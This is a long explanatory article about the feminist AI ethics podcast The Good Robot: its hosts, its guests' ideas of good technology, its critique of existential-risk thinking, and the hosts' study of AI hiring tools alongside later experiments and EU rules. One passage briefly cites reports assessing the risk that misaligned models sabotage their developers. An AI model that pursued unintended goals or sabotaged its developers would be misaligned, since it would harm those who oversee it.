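# The Good Robot: Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney's feminist podcast on AI ethics

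## What is The Good Robot, and what does it ask?

The Good Robot is a podcast about gender, feminism and technology. Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney started it in 2021, when both were postdoctoral researchers at the University of Cambridge. In most episodes they interview a guest, usually an academic, an activist or someone from the technology industry. They ask each guest what makes a technology good, whether good technology can exist, and what feminism can do to bring it about. Artificial intelligence comes up constantly, but episodes also cover drone warfare, food law, lithium mining and comedy.

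Drage began her career in financial technology and co-founded a company that sold Spanish ham online, according to Machine Ethics' *Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney*. She received a doctorate from the universities of Bologna and Granada in 2019. McInerney, who published as Kerry Mackereth until about 2023, wrote her doctoral thesis on women's hunger strikes in prisons and immigration detention centres, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Politics and International Studies' *The Good Robot Podcast*.

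Drage is still at Cambridge, where she is a Senior Research Fellow and Co-Director of the Narratives and Justice Programme, according to *Eleanor Drage*, her speaker page for re:publica 2026, a Berlin technology conference. McInerney's position is less clear. *Dr Kerry McInerney*, an undated profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), lists her as a Senior Research Fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), the Cambridge research centre on AI and society where both hosts have worked. But in the June 2026 episode *The Battle Over Data Centers with Tara Merk*, Drage introduced the podcast as hers alone "because Kerry's gone", without saying where or why.

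The podcast began as part of the Gender and Technology Project, which the Centre for Gender Studies ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) from October 2020 to October 2022. Both hosts held posts on the project during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Politics and International Studies said the project would give the AI industry "practical tools" for building fairer systems. According to the LCFI, a donor, Christina Gaw, funded it. The hosts then moved to the LCFI to work on Desirable Digitalisation, a €3.8 million project with funding from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, which also replaced Gaw as the podcast's funder.

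Each episode comes with a transcript and a reading list that the guest has written or picked. In June 2023 the hosts added a second format, the Hot Take, in which they discuss a subject with each other instead of interviewing a guest. AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) announced the format with an episode on the Future of Life Institute's open letter about pausing AI development. By September 2024 a new episode was coming out every two weeks, according to Hernandes, McInerney and Drage's guide for scholars who want to try podcasting, *Academic Podcasting*. *Academic Podcasting* argues that podcasts widen access because they have no paywall and guests don't need a visa to appear, but acknowledges that audio excludes deaf people and those who do not speak English. The transcripts partly solve the problem for deaf people.

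The podcast's page on its hosting service showed 111 episodes in January 2026. By 20 October 2026, the directory radio.de showed 125 in its listing for *The Good Robot*, the newest from 29 September. The five latest all name Drage as host, and four of them are about disability, on subjects including cochlear implants in India and accessible design in Russia. Two episodes from shortly before those discuss who should own data centres. AIhub posted the first, with Friederike von Franqué of Wikimedia Germany, on 26 May and the second, with the political scientist Tara Merk, on 8 June (*The Good Robot podcast*, 2026).

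### The question and its terms

To answer "What is good technology?", a guest needs a standard for judging it. Guests can answer "Is it even possible?" by saying no, or by saying that people would do better without some particular technology. "How can feminism help us work towards it?" is much less open, because it assumes that feminism does help. At launch, the hosts asked more neutrally what feminism had to say about the matter. By 2026 Drage was asking Merk about "feminist or pro-justice ways of thinking", which is broader than feminism alone.

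The hosts call the "good robot" a provocation. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology* explains that they want listeners to doubt the name's apparent promise that somebody can build one, and to ask "whose idea of 'good' prevails" when people talk about technology. Suppose a town council installs a network of cameras and calls it good for public safety. Residents who are filmed every time they walk to the shops may have a different idea of good, but the council's idea determines what gets built.

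The hosts use "feminism" to mean the study and criticism of how power is distributed through gender, race and related hierarchies. Advocacy for women is only a part of it. In a 2021 interview with them, for example, Catherine D'Ignazio, who directs the Data + Feminism Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a filing cabinet of empty folders made by the artist Mimi Onuoha. The folders carry the titles of datasets that nobody has collected, such as federal figures on maternal deaths in the United States. A feminist with a narrower focus might ask for the missing numbers, but D'Ignazio also wanted to know which authority was responsible for collecting them, why it had not spent the money, and why the gaps so often concern people with little standing.

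The other term that recurs in the hosts' work is performativity, which comes from the philosopher Judith Butler. Butler argued that repeated acts of naming and doing produce categories such as gender, rather than merely expressing categories that already exist, as common sense holds. On this view, software that sorts faces into male and female helps maintain those categories rather than simply detecting a fact about each person. Its designers decided that there would be two categories and what a face in each should look like, and everyone who passes the camera is then treated accordingly. A more accurate classifier would still have this effect. The hosts rely on this idea in their own research on AI hiring tools.

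### What the guests answer

Neema Iyer, who founded Pollicy, a civic technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda, gave the plainest standard. In Mackereth's *Neema Iyer on Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy*, an episode from January 2022, she said that good technology is anything that improves people's lives without harming them. Bicycles meet that standard, apart from occasional accidents, and so do vaccines. Digital products are trickier because developers in Silicon Valley tend to assume fast connections, recent phones and users who read English. In Uganda, by Iyer's figures, between 30 and 50 per cent of people have any internet access, and women have less than men.

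By the end of the answer, Iyer had moved from a standard of no harm to one of "the least amount of harm". Hardly anything that millions of people use would pass a no-harm test. A least-harm test is more usable, but someone has to weigh one group's injury against another group's benefit, and the definition doesn't specify who.

Asked on The Good Robot what good technology is, D'Ignazio replied, "Good for whom, and by whom?" Collecting data and employing people who can use it costs a lot of money, so if nobody raises that question, companies decide it by default, and "good" comes to mean profitable. D'Ignazio would rather talk about justice. She thinks auditing algorithms for unequal effects is useful but is not the solution, and because companies answer to shareholders, she expects more from government regulation than from reform within the firms.

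D'Ignazio said that what is good for corporations is "fundamentally in tension" with what is good for communities. As evidence, she pointed to Google's dismissal of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models (Google said Gebru had resigned). One episode at one company under pressure is limited support for such a general claim, and firms also profit by making things that benefit communities, such as bicycles and vaccines. D'Ignazio herself allowed that industry is "not monolithic", and was encouraged by the Google workers who were forming a union.

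Jason Edward Lewis approached the question through design. Lewis, who is Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan, teaches computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal. In The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), he said that good technology responds to local conditions. He objected that systems built for hundreds of millions of people assume a universal user, and so overwrite things that matter to particular communities, though he did not deny that people have gained enormously from them.

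In the same interview, Lewis made one of the podcast's more useful arguments, about the word "bias". Engineers usually treat bias as a skew in the data that better mathematics can correct. Lewis asked the hosts to imagine a system with no faults in its data, algorithm or arithmetic. Its effects could still be unjust, because the fault might be in somebody's decision about what to build. His example was the network of surveillance cameras that can follow everyone in a British town. Eliminating errors from the face recognition program would not change the decision to watch the whole town. Critics of surveillance have said similar things for years, but the argument shows why a fairness test cannot establish whether software is good.

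The local standard doesn't specify who belongs to the community or who speaks for it. Lewis counts a Hawaiian in Montreal, a Cree person from Winnipeg and a Māori person in New Zealand as a kind of community because they share interests and values, but they might still want different things from a piece of software.

Merk, who studies collective ownership of digital services at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, said that good technology puts the people it serves first, is accountable to them, and gives them some way to change how it works, such as ownership. Her example was wind turbines in Germany, where residents who had objected to a turbine on the edge of town sometimes came to accept it, and even became proud of it, once they co-owned it and shared the income. She would like to try the same with data centres. Citing figures from the consultancy McKinsey, she told Drage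 that large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon control 30 to 40 per cent of the market, and that smaller cloud providers and AI companies control another 20 per cent.

Merk has also run workshops in which people draw the data centre they would want. One group drew a glass building, and others added a sauna, or greenhouses to use up the heat. The drawings had little in common beyond openness, and participants usually got stuck on how to pay for what they had drawn. A cooperative data centre group did serve Germany's cooperative banks for over 50 years, but it merged with a competitor in 2015 and lost its cooperative status. Merk is still trying to find out why.

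Another guest, Tenzin Priyadarshi, who heads an ethics centre at MIT named after the Dalai Lama, discussed whether people should try to make machines intelligent, wise or empathetic. The Good Robot's description of its episode with Thuy Linh Tu, a scholar of race and culture, says that technology is good when it disperses power and bad when it concentrates it. Hat and Nell, two campaigners from Stop Oxevision, opposed the spread of surveillance equipment on mental health wards in the United Kingdom. Their campaign illustrates why the hosts ask whether good technology is possible, because it opposes the rollout rather than asking for a better version of the product.

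### Can anyone use answers this different?

One guest judges technology by its effects, another by who profits from it, another by how well it fits a place, and another by who can change it. An engineer could fairly complain that these standards answer different questions, which makes them hard to rank and even harder to turn into a rule for building something. The complaint has some merit because the project that gave rise to the podcast promised the industry practical tools.

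The hosts reply that they want the variety. When Iyer said that equality with men is a poor definition of feminism because rich and poor men have such different freedoms, one of the hosts agreed that the meaning is "so contextual, and it should keep on shifting". McInerney told D'Ignazio that hearing people's different ideas of a feminist project is one of the things the hosts love about the podcast. The Good Robot's website presents the hosts' essay collection in the same spirit, as a book in which some contributors want more inclusive AI and others want to get off social media altogether. The hosts seem to think that a single definition fixed in advance would reflect the views of particular people, and that the podcast's purpose is to ask who those people are.

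That is a decent reason not to start with a rule, but a weaker reason for never arriving at one, and a guest on the podcast can get there when a host asks. In The Good Robot's *The Future of Data Centers and Digital Sovereignty with Friederike von Franque*, von Franqué first said that good technology takes the long view and serves the public good, which is vague. Drage then asked her "more tangibly" what makes a good data centre and what makes a bad one. Von Franqué listed the cleanest available technology, recyclable materials, decent working conditions, and inspection by outsiders, including ordinary citizens. Later she gave the British government advice specific enough for a planning officer to use. She said it should map existing data centres, put new ones where somebody can use the waste heat, make the operators pay for the pipes, and replace the fossil fuel in the emergency generators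 that they test every month.

The guests' answers can also be compared when they are about the same thing. Von Franqué thinks a data centre needs to make money to last, and is content for the giant cloud companies to carry on alongside publicly minded ones. Merk sees the growing dominance of those companies as dangerous, and D'Ignazio doubts that a firm which answers to shareholders can put justice first. They disagree about whether profit is compatible with good technology, and evidence could inform the question. Von Franqué cites Stockholm, where the city laid fibre-optic cable to every home and rented it to commercial providers, which made internet access fast and cheap. But each guest talks only to the hosts, who mostly agree with each one. Drage responded to von Franqué's plan with "I'm sold", and two weeks later Merk's more sceptical view of the same companies got an equally warm reception.

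## What does the podcast say about existential risk and AI safety?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The hosts have discussed the idea several times, most fully in the episode *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. Schuster teaches English at Western University in Ontario, and Woods teaches communication studies at McMaster University. They co-wrote *Calamity Theory* (2021), a critique of the philosophy behind the study of existential risk.

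They focus on Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A nuclear war that killed everyone would meet the first half of the definition, and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might meet the second, even if billions of people were still alive.

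Two related ideas come up in the same conversations: transhumanism, a movement to extend human capacities and lifespan through technology, and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Critics often treat these and several other views as one ideology. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* disputes this grouping. Someone can reject both ideas and still worry about extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive.

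Woods made two errors in the interview. He dated Bostrom's paper to 2003, and he said that some people give AI a one in six chance of driving humans extinct this century. One in six is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years. Ord put the chance from AI alone at one in ten.

### The case against Bostrom

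Schuster objected that Bostrom's definition is about "intelligent life" and doesn't mention humans or animals. He also thinks Bostrom never explains intelligence beyond narrow, scientific reasoning, when people have emotional, artistic and social intelligence too. He asked why superintelligence couldn't mean caring for the planet and for each other.

The wording is odd because it leaves room for descendants unlike us. *Existential risk*, an entry on the website GreaterWrong, reports that Bostrom's institute at Oxford said "humanity" in this context does not mean only the species *Homo sapiens*. A richer idea of intelligence doesn't make a dangerous machine safer, since a machine with great social intelligence would be better at persuading people. AI safety researchers' basic worry is that a very capable system might not care about anyone. Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence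 can go with almost any goal. If he is right, somebody would have to make the machine care, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

Schuster's objection to the second half of the definition was stronger. Bostrom's types of existential disaster include "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, and "crunches", in which people survive but never become something more than human. If everyone in the year 5000 were healthy, free and content but still died at about ninety, and humanity could never get any further, Bostrom would have to count that as an existential disaster. Schuster called this astonishing, and plenty of people who fear extinction would agree with him. But the fear that AI could kill everyone depends only on the first half of the definition.

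McInerney brought up the famines of the British Empire, which threatened the existence of the groups that suffered them, and asked why the field does not treat such violence as existential. Woods answered that Bostrom and Ord define existential risk in a way that excludes past genocides, and that the field's language about them can be offensive, as if they were blips on the way to a grander future. He has a point about the language, since Bostrom wrote that even the worst catastrophes so far, including the world wars, are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Woods also cited the Indigenous environmental scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who finds it strange that white settlers have begun to fear an apocalypse when Indigenous peoples have been living through one for centuries.

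The defence is that Bostrom is ranking events by size. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) explains the scheme Bostrom later used with Milan Ćirković, in which an existential risk is "transgenerational in scope and terminal in intensity". Genocide can end a people, but the rest of humanity survives. A seismologist who ranks the Chilean earthquake of 1960 above the one that destroyed Lisbon in 1755 is not belittling the dead of Lisbon. This answers the charge that the ranking denies past atrocities, but it is a weaker defence if people use the ranking to decide what deserves money and attention, because everything short of extinction can then look small.

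Schuster also said in the interview that very few people in the field mention animal extinction, although it is the best available evidence of how extinction happens. He cited the Indigenous writer Winona LaDuke, who argues that animal extinctions always go along with the oppression of people. He added that researchers hope to give machines human values, though humans have never aligned their own values with those of other animals. This is close to an argument for taking AI risk seriously, because humans have wiped out many species without hating them, by being more capable and wanting the land. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the AI version the "gorilla problem", because gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide.

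Woods found it ironic that transhumanists want superintelligence but also fear it more than anything else. The two attitudes are compatible, as he half conceded when he said that they want a good version and hope to avoid a bad one. Governments feel the same way about nuclear power. McInerney's version of the irony is harder to answer. She points out that building the machines takes enormous amounts of energy and material, while the benefits go to a few and climate change does the most harm to the poorest.

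Finally, Schuster said that the field neglects consent and participation. He had heard a well-known scholar propose triggering volcanic eruptions to cool the planet, with no mention of asking the people who live nearby, many of them Indigenous. If the scholar did leave them out, that is a serious omission. But Schuster generalized too far from one lecture by one unnamed person when he said that the field rarely mentions coordination or cooperation. Much of the field's policy work is about getting rival companies and governments to cooperate.

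Both guests made concessions. Woods said that the field is changing fast, that their book deals with its early philosophical model, and that many people now working under its name do policy-relevant risk analysis without the extreme assumptions. Schuster credited Bostrom with imagination and thinks it is sensible to invent utopias and dystopias. Both object to how philosophers describe and value the future. Neither argued that the chance of an AI catastrophe is low, so a reader could accept all their objections and still think the risk is real.

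### The pause letter and the race with China

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The hosts responded with their first Hot Take episode, *The Future of Life's Call for a Pause on 'Giant AI'*, subtitled "Doomsday or Distraction?". They discussed the description of large language models as "foundational", the rhetoric of an AI "race", how distant harms get more attention than present ones, and how race and gender shape what people count as an existential risk. They later re-uploaded the episode to correct their claim that Bostrom, who is associated with the institute, was one of its founders.

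The worry about "foundational" is that the word makes the models sound inevitable. Engineers use it because they can build many products on one model, but you also can't remove a foundation once the house is built. The complaint is odd because the letter asked companies to stop, though a six-month stop implies that they will start again. The letter also condemned the race among AI labs as "out-of-control" and raised questions about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control. The hosts and the signatories shared some worries, at least about the race.

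In her own research for *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), McInerney used daily news alerts to follow American coverage of the "AI arms race" with China in 2022 and 2023, then closely analysed the language. She argues that commentators present the contest as a clash between civilisations, which makes cooperation look hopeless. One journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and the "docility" of its citizens. A US Air Force general suggested in July 2023 that America has a moral compass because it is a Judeo-Christian society, and that "not everybody does".

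She connects this language to the "Yellow Peril", the old Western fear of invasion or domination from Asia. She says this fear treats everyone of Chinese descent as an arm of the Chinese state. She compares the present with the 1980s, when Americans feared Japanese carmakers and two laid-off car workers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death. Her recent example is the China Initiative, a US Department of Justice programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

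The quotations show that prominent people talk this way, but not how common it is, because McInerney didn't count, and search terms such as "China US AI competition" were bound to turn up stories about competition. The figure of 88 per cent also doesn't show that talk about AI caused the prosecutions. Her recommendations hardly depend on either point. She asks writers to question whether "arms race" is the right phrase, and to criticise the Chinese government, including for its violence against the Uyghurs, without blaming Chinese culture or people.

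The rhetoric has continued since. Povolny's *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (2025) reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir told analysts that "we are at war with China". By 2026 people were using this rhetoric against those who warn about extinction. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* describes how allies of the US technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. McInerney and the people who fear extinction are therefore on the same side, at least on this question.

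### Hype and transhumanism

Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, run a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI. In the Good Robot episode *Why You Shouldn't Believe the AI Hype*, Hanna defined hype as excitement about a set of tools, fueled by the fear of missing out and stirred up mostly to sell things. Hype differs from a con because the people spreading it often believe it. Bender would like people to stop saying "artificial intelligence" and instead name what they have built, such as a classification system or a machine for producing synthetic media.

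That would improve many conversations. A council that buys "AI" for its benefits office may not know what it has bought. If the product were described as "a program that guesses which claimants are lying", councillors would ask some questions about it.

Bender also said that the text language models produce is "useless" because it expresses nobody's ideas. This doesn't follow, since a program written by a language model can run, and do good or harm, whether or not it expresses anyone's ideas. Events have also contradicted the claim. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents inside their own companies, and the *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examines the risks from these agents.

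Bender and Hanna did not argue directly about extinction on The Good Robot, but they did later, while promoting their book *The AI Con*. They told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that AI's boosters and its "doomers" are two sides of the same coin.

The filmmaker and academic Alexander Thomas made a similar argument to Drage's in an episode that AIhub posted in May 2025. Thomas, who wrote *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), thinks transhumanists are obsessed with extremes and expect AI to bring either radical abundance or total extinction. He also accuses them of reducing life to information processing, which he calls a kind of "IQ fetishism". This seems a fair description of some wealthy enthusiasts. But people can be both excited and frightened by a technology without being wrong about either, and an estimate like Ord's one in ten leaves a nine in ten chance of another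 outcome.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The word "distraction" in the Hot Take's subtitle implies that hearing about extinction makes people care less about biased software or lost jobs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim through three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were.

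The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the distraction argument. But that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third study. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

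This is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, but it doesn't settle the hosts' complaint, which was about how much attention each kind of harm gets. A respondent can rate every danger as serious, but ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space. The participants also read only a few headlines, once, and years of coverage could have a different effect.

People who fear extinction may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

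The philosopher Huw Price, the first academic director of the LCFI, offers a more basic reply to the podcast. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. By his rough figures, commercial aviation has one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe. Anyone who dismisses the risk therefore has to be extremely sure the disaster won't happen, and objections to the politics or funders of those who raise it don't provide that certainty. Price also asks why people can't care about both kinds of harm, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

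A familiar weakness of Price's principle is that if a big enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, people can demand attention for almost anything by describing something terrible. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His answer relies heavily on those experts, and the hosts would want to know who they are and who chose them.

When the hosts recorded the Hot Take, the case for fearing misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, rested mostly on argument. Developers have since begun to publish assessments of their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned behaviour would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed a later Anthropic report in October 2026. Its best guess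 was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The podcast does not seem to have hosted a guest to defend the existential-risk view. Judging by their titles, none of the 30 episodes that AIhub posted between June 2023 and June 2026 is meant to argue for it. A guest who held that view would probably have caught the mistake about the one-in-six figure, and could have told Schuster why a superintelligence might not care for the planet.

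## What did the hosts' studies of hiring tools and films find?

In October 2022 the hosts published a critique of companies that sell AI for hiring. Four months later, they and two colleagues published a count of the AI scientists in a century of films. Journalists covered both studies widely, and often credited the authors with findings that weren't in the papers.

### What hiring companies promise

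Drage and Mackereth's *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022) examined how Retorio, HireVue and myInterview marketed their software for assessing job interviews. The companies offered to score candidates on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) without a human recruiter's prejudices. Debiasing means trying to make an AI system fairer, for example by removing information about gender or race.

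Drage and McInerney used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text uses words and whose interests that serves. They searched 599 web pages from Retorio, 579 from HireVue and 97 from myInterview, plus nine white papers, for "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", then analysed the passages they found. They chose these companies partly because they published the most about reducing bias, and partly because journalists had already debunked some of their claims. The sample may therefore overrepresent companies that make dubious claims. But they also checked a trade website's list of ten leading video interview tools and found that five claimed to reduce bias without giving evidence.

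Retorio advertised models that were "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Another company, Censia, sold an "anonymous mode" that hides names, gender and signs of race until the recruiter switches it off. Drage and Mackereth object that nobody can remove gender and race from a person, because they are systems of power that have already affected what jobs she has had, how she speaks, and what the employer thinks a competent person sounds like. A program that deletes the word "female" from an application may still leave in, for example, a three-year gap for looking after children. Amazon had this problem with a recruitment engine that picked up proxies for gender in CVs and marked women down, and it abandoned the engine in 2018.

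The objection fits Censia better than Retorio. By its own account, Retorio compared average personality scores between men and women and between racial groups, and would adjust the scores if the averages differed significantly. That requires knowing people's gender and race, so the company was paying attention to both, despite its slogan. Comparing groups is a sensible check, but it can't show that the scores measure personality, because randomly assigned scores would also pass.

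HireVue told customers that "the more talent you can interview", the greater their opportunity to diversify. Drage and Mackereth call this technosolutionism: treating a social or political problem as one that a technical product can solve. A company that buys the software can feel it has dealt with diversity without asking why its women engineers are paid less or keep leaving. That may well happen, but Drage and Mackereth don't give an example of a customer that did less about pay or harassment after buying the software. Like the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, this is a prediction about what people will neglect, and it needs testing. Drage and Mackereth also accept that the tools may help some recruiters hire a more diverse workforce.

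Retorio claimed to get "personality insights" from candidates' speech, gestures and micro-expressions (tiny facial movements). Drage and Mackereth compare this with the work of Katherine Blackford, who in the early twentieth century devised a system for judging job applicants by their faces, using methods rooted in scientific racism. That history doesn't prove Retorio's method wrong, and the paper's better evidence comes from journalists. In 2021 reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting tried the software on test candidates. Glasses lowered the score for conscientiousness, and art or a bookshelf in the background raised it. A headscarf lowered the score for neuroticism, which would probably help the person wearing it. As Drage and Mackereth acknowledge, this doesn't prove racial bias, but it does show that the software partly scored candidates on their surroundings.

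myInterview sold a feature called PhraseID, which lists the commonest keywords among candidates so that recruiters can filter for "the right cultural fit". Drage and Mackereth argue that such tools help to produce the ideal candidate they claim to find, which is performativity applied to recruitment. The employer says which traits it wants, the software rewards applicants who display them, and applicants learn to display them. Some universities already coach students for AI interviews.

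The hosts used their own podcast as a source for this argument. Wendy Chun, a scholar of digital media, had told them in a 2021 interview that models trained on sexist data will "only be validated as correct if they make sexist predictions". Suppose a bank has mostly promoted men, and a developer tests a model by checking whether it picks out the people the bank promoted. A model that rated women fairly would score worse. Chun said that in such systems "truth equals repetition". This is a real problem, and Chun explains it well, but it arises only if developers test models against biased past decisions. They could use people's later work or ratings by outsiders instead, though those can be biased too.

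The paper ends with three recommendations:

- Developers should look beyond individual cases of bias to the inequalities behind them, and ask whether their product shifts power towards marginalised people.
- Human resources departments should learn the limits of the tools, and make suppliers disclose exactly where a product uses AI and how it evaluates candidates.
- Regulators and AI ethicists should scrutinise the companies' claims. Candidates should know when software is assessing them, and be able to ask for another method.

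A manager could write the demand for disclosure into a contract right away, but it is much less clear what practical steps a programmer should take to shift power.

### The Personality Machine and the headlines

Six computer science students at Cambridge worked with the hosts to build the "Personality Machine", which rates the person in a photograph on the Big Five personality traits. According to the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*, arbitrary changes in expression, clothing, lighting or background could produce radically different readings, as could changes to the picture's brightness, contrast or saturation. Euan Ong, one of the students, said that such models learn from pictures of other people and often find spurious links between personality and unrelated properties of the image. He called the machine "a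 toy version of the sorts of models we believe are used in practice". The demonstration shows how easily such a model can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often commercial ones do.

Reporters were less careful. Silicon Republic's *AI that promotes objectivity in recruitment is ‘pseudoscience’, study finds* (2022) said the study had "replicated a commercial AI model". Landi (2022) reported in the *Independent* that recruitment AI "is discriminating against people over random changes in clothing or lighting", in an article titled *AI tools to aid more diverse recruitment are ‘pseudoscience’, researchers say*. Vallance's BBC News article, *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias*, opened by stating that the tools "do not reduce bias or improve diversity".

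Drage and Mackereth did not test the companies' algorithms or track whether candidates were hired, and they wrote that their paper did not focus on discriminatory outcomes. They acknowledged that HireVue, the best established of the three companies, had already dropped AI from its video analysis after an external audit and now analysed keywords in candidates' answers. The hosts and their university are partly to blame for the headlines, because the press release had "spurious and dangerous" in its title and Drage told Vallance that video analysis had "no scientific basis".

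Vallance also reported the view of Hayfa Mohdzaini of the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a professional body. She said that AI could increase diversity by filtering a larger pool of candidates, but could also miss good ones if its rules or training data were poor. The institute's research suggested that 8 per cent of employers used AI to select candidates. In the survey the hosts cited, the share using it for recruitment was 24 per cent.

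### What happened when economists tested hiring software

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci ran two field experiments for *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024). In the first, they advertised a real web developer job in the United States and received 726 applications, about three-quarters of them from men. They invited all the applicants to type answers to five interview questions, telling some, chosen at random, that AI would evaluate the answers and others that a hiring team would. When told a hiring team would evaluate them, 52 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men completed the interview. When told AI would, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for women and 13 points lower for men. The researchers' surveys suggest that women expected less bias from the software than from people.

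In the second experiment, 507 people from the technology industry, most with experience of hiring, each rated four of the applicants. They scored women about 3 points out of 100 lower than men when they could see first names, but equally when the researchers hid the names. When evaluators saw both the names and the AI's scores, which hardly differed by gender, the gap was about 1 point and no longer statistically significant. So hiding information about gender can do some good, even if gender is also the system of power the hosts describe.

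In a later and larger experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,296 applicants for three kinds of technology job, then had professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in the AI's shortlists than in the recruiters', and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher.

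The AI's scores were also generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because getting hired doesn't mean someone does the job well. Many large employers also use the same platform, and some may have hired people because its software scored them highly.

The automated process also lost more applicants. Only 40 per cent completed a recorded interview with no interviewer present, while 68 per cent of those invited to a live online interview took part. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, so an employer that gained some women through the scoring could still lose others because of the format.

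These results count against the Cambridge team's warning that AI may make workforces more uniform. They hardly affect the hosts' objection to reading character from faces, because the software in the 2024 experiments scored typed answers and the 2026 tool scored transcripts, without analysing faces or voices. The 2026 tool's makers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts, which should avoid the worst of the problem Chun described if the experts were fair.

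Other hiring software may do worse, so an employer can't conclude from one good tool that the next will be fair. Avery and colleagues cite 2025 research by Carvajal and colleagues, and by Wilson and Caliskan, as evidence that algorithms can replicate and amplify human bias, and describe the findings on CV-screening software as mixed.

### The European rules

When the hosts wrote their paper, the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. It classed hiring software as "high risk", but the hosts complained that nobody had yet defined the resulting obligations. Since February 2025, the final Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance extends the ban to job applicants. An employer in the EU therefore can't use a program that claims to detect nervousness in a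 candidate's face. It is less clear whether the ban covers a program that claims to detect conscientiousness, because conscientiousness is a personality trait and not an emotion.

The ban doesn't cover software that evaluates transcripts, but the Act still classes it as high-risk. Its developers will have to examine their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, and employers will have to tell candidates that they are using it. That meets part of the hosts' third recommendation, though the Act doesn't let candidates insist on another method. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules for hiring software now start on 2 December 2027.

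### Who makes AI in films?

The hosts wrote *Who makes AI?* (2023) with Stephen Cave, the director of the LCFI, and Kanta Dihal, who also worked there. They examined influential films from 1920 to 2020 and, as they expected, found few women among the AI researchers portrayed. AI appeared in 142 of the films, and 86 of those 142 included at least one AI researcher. Nine of the 116 researchers, or 8 per cent, were women. No woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films.

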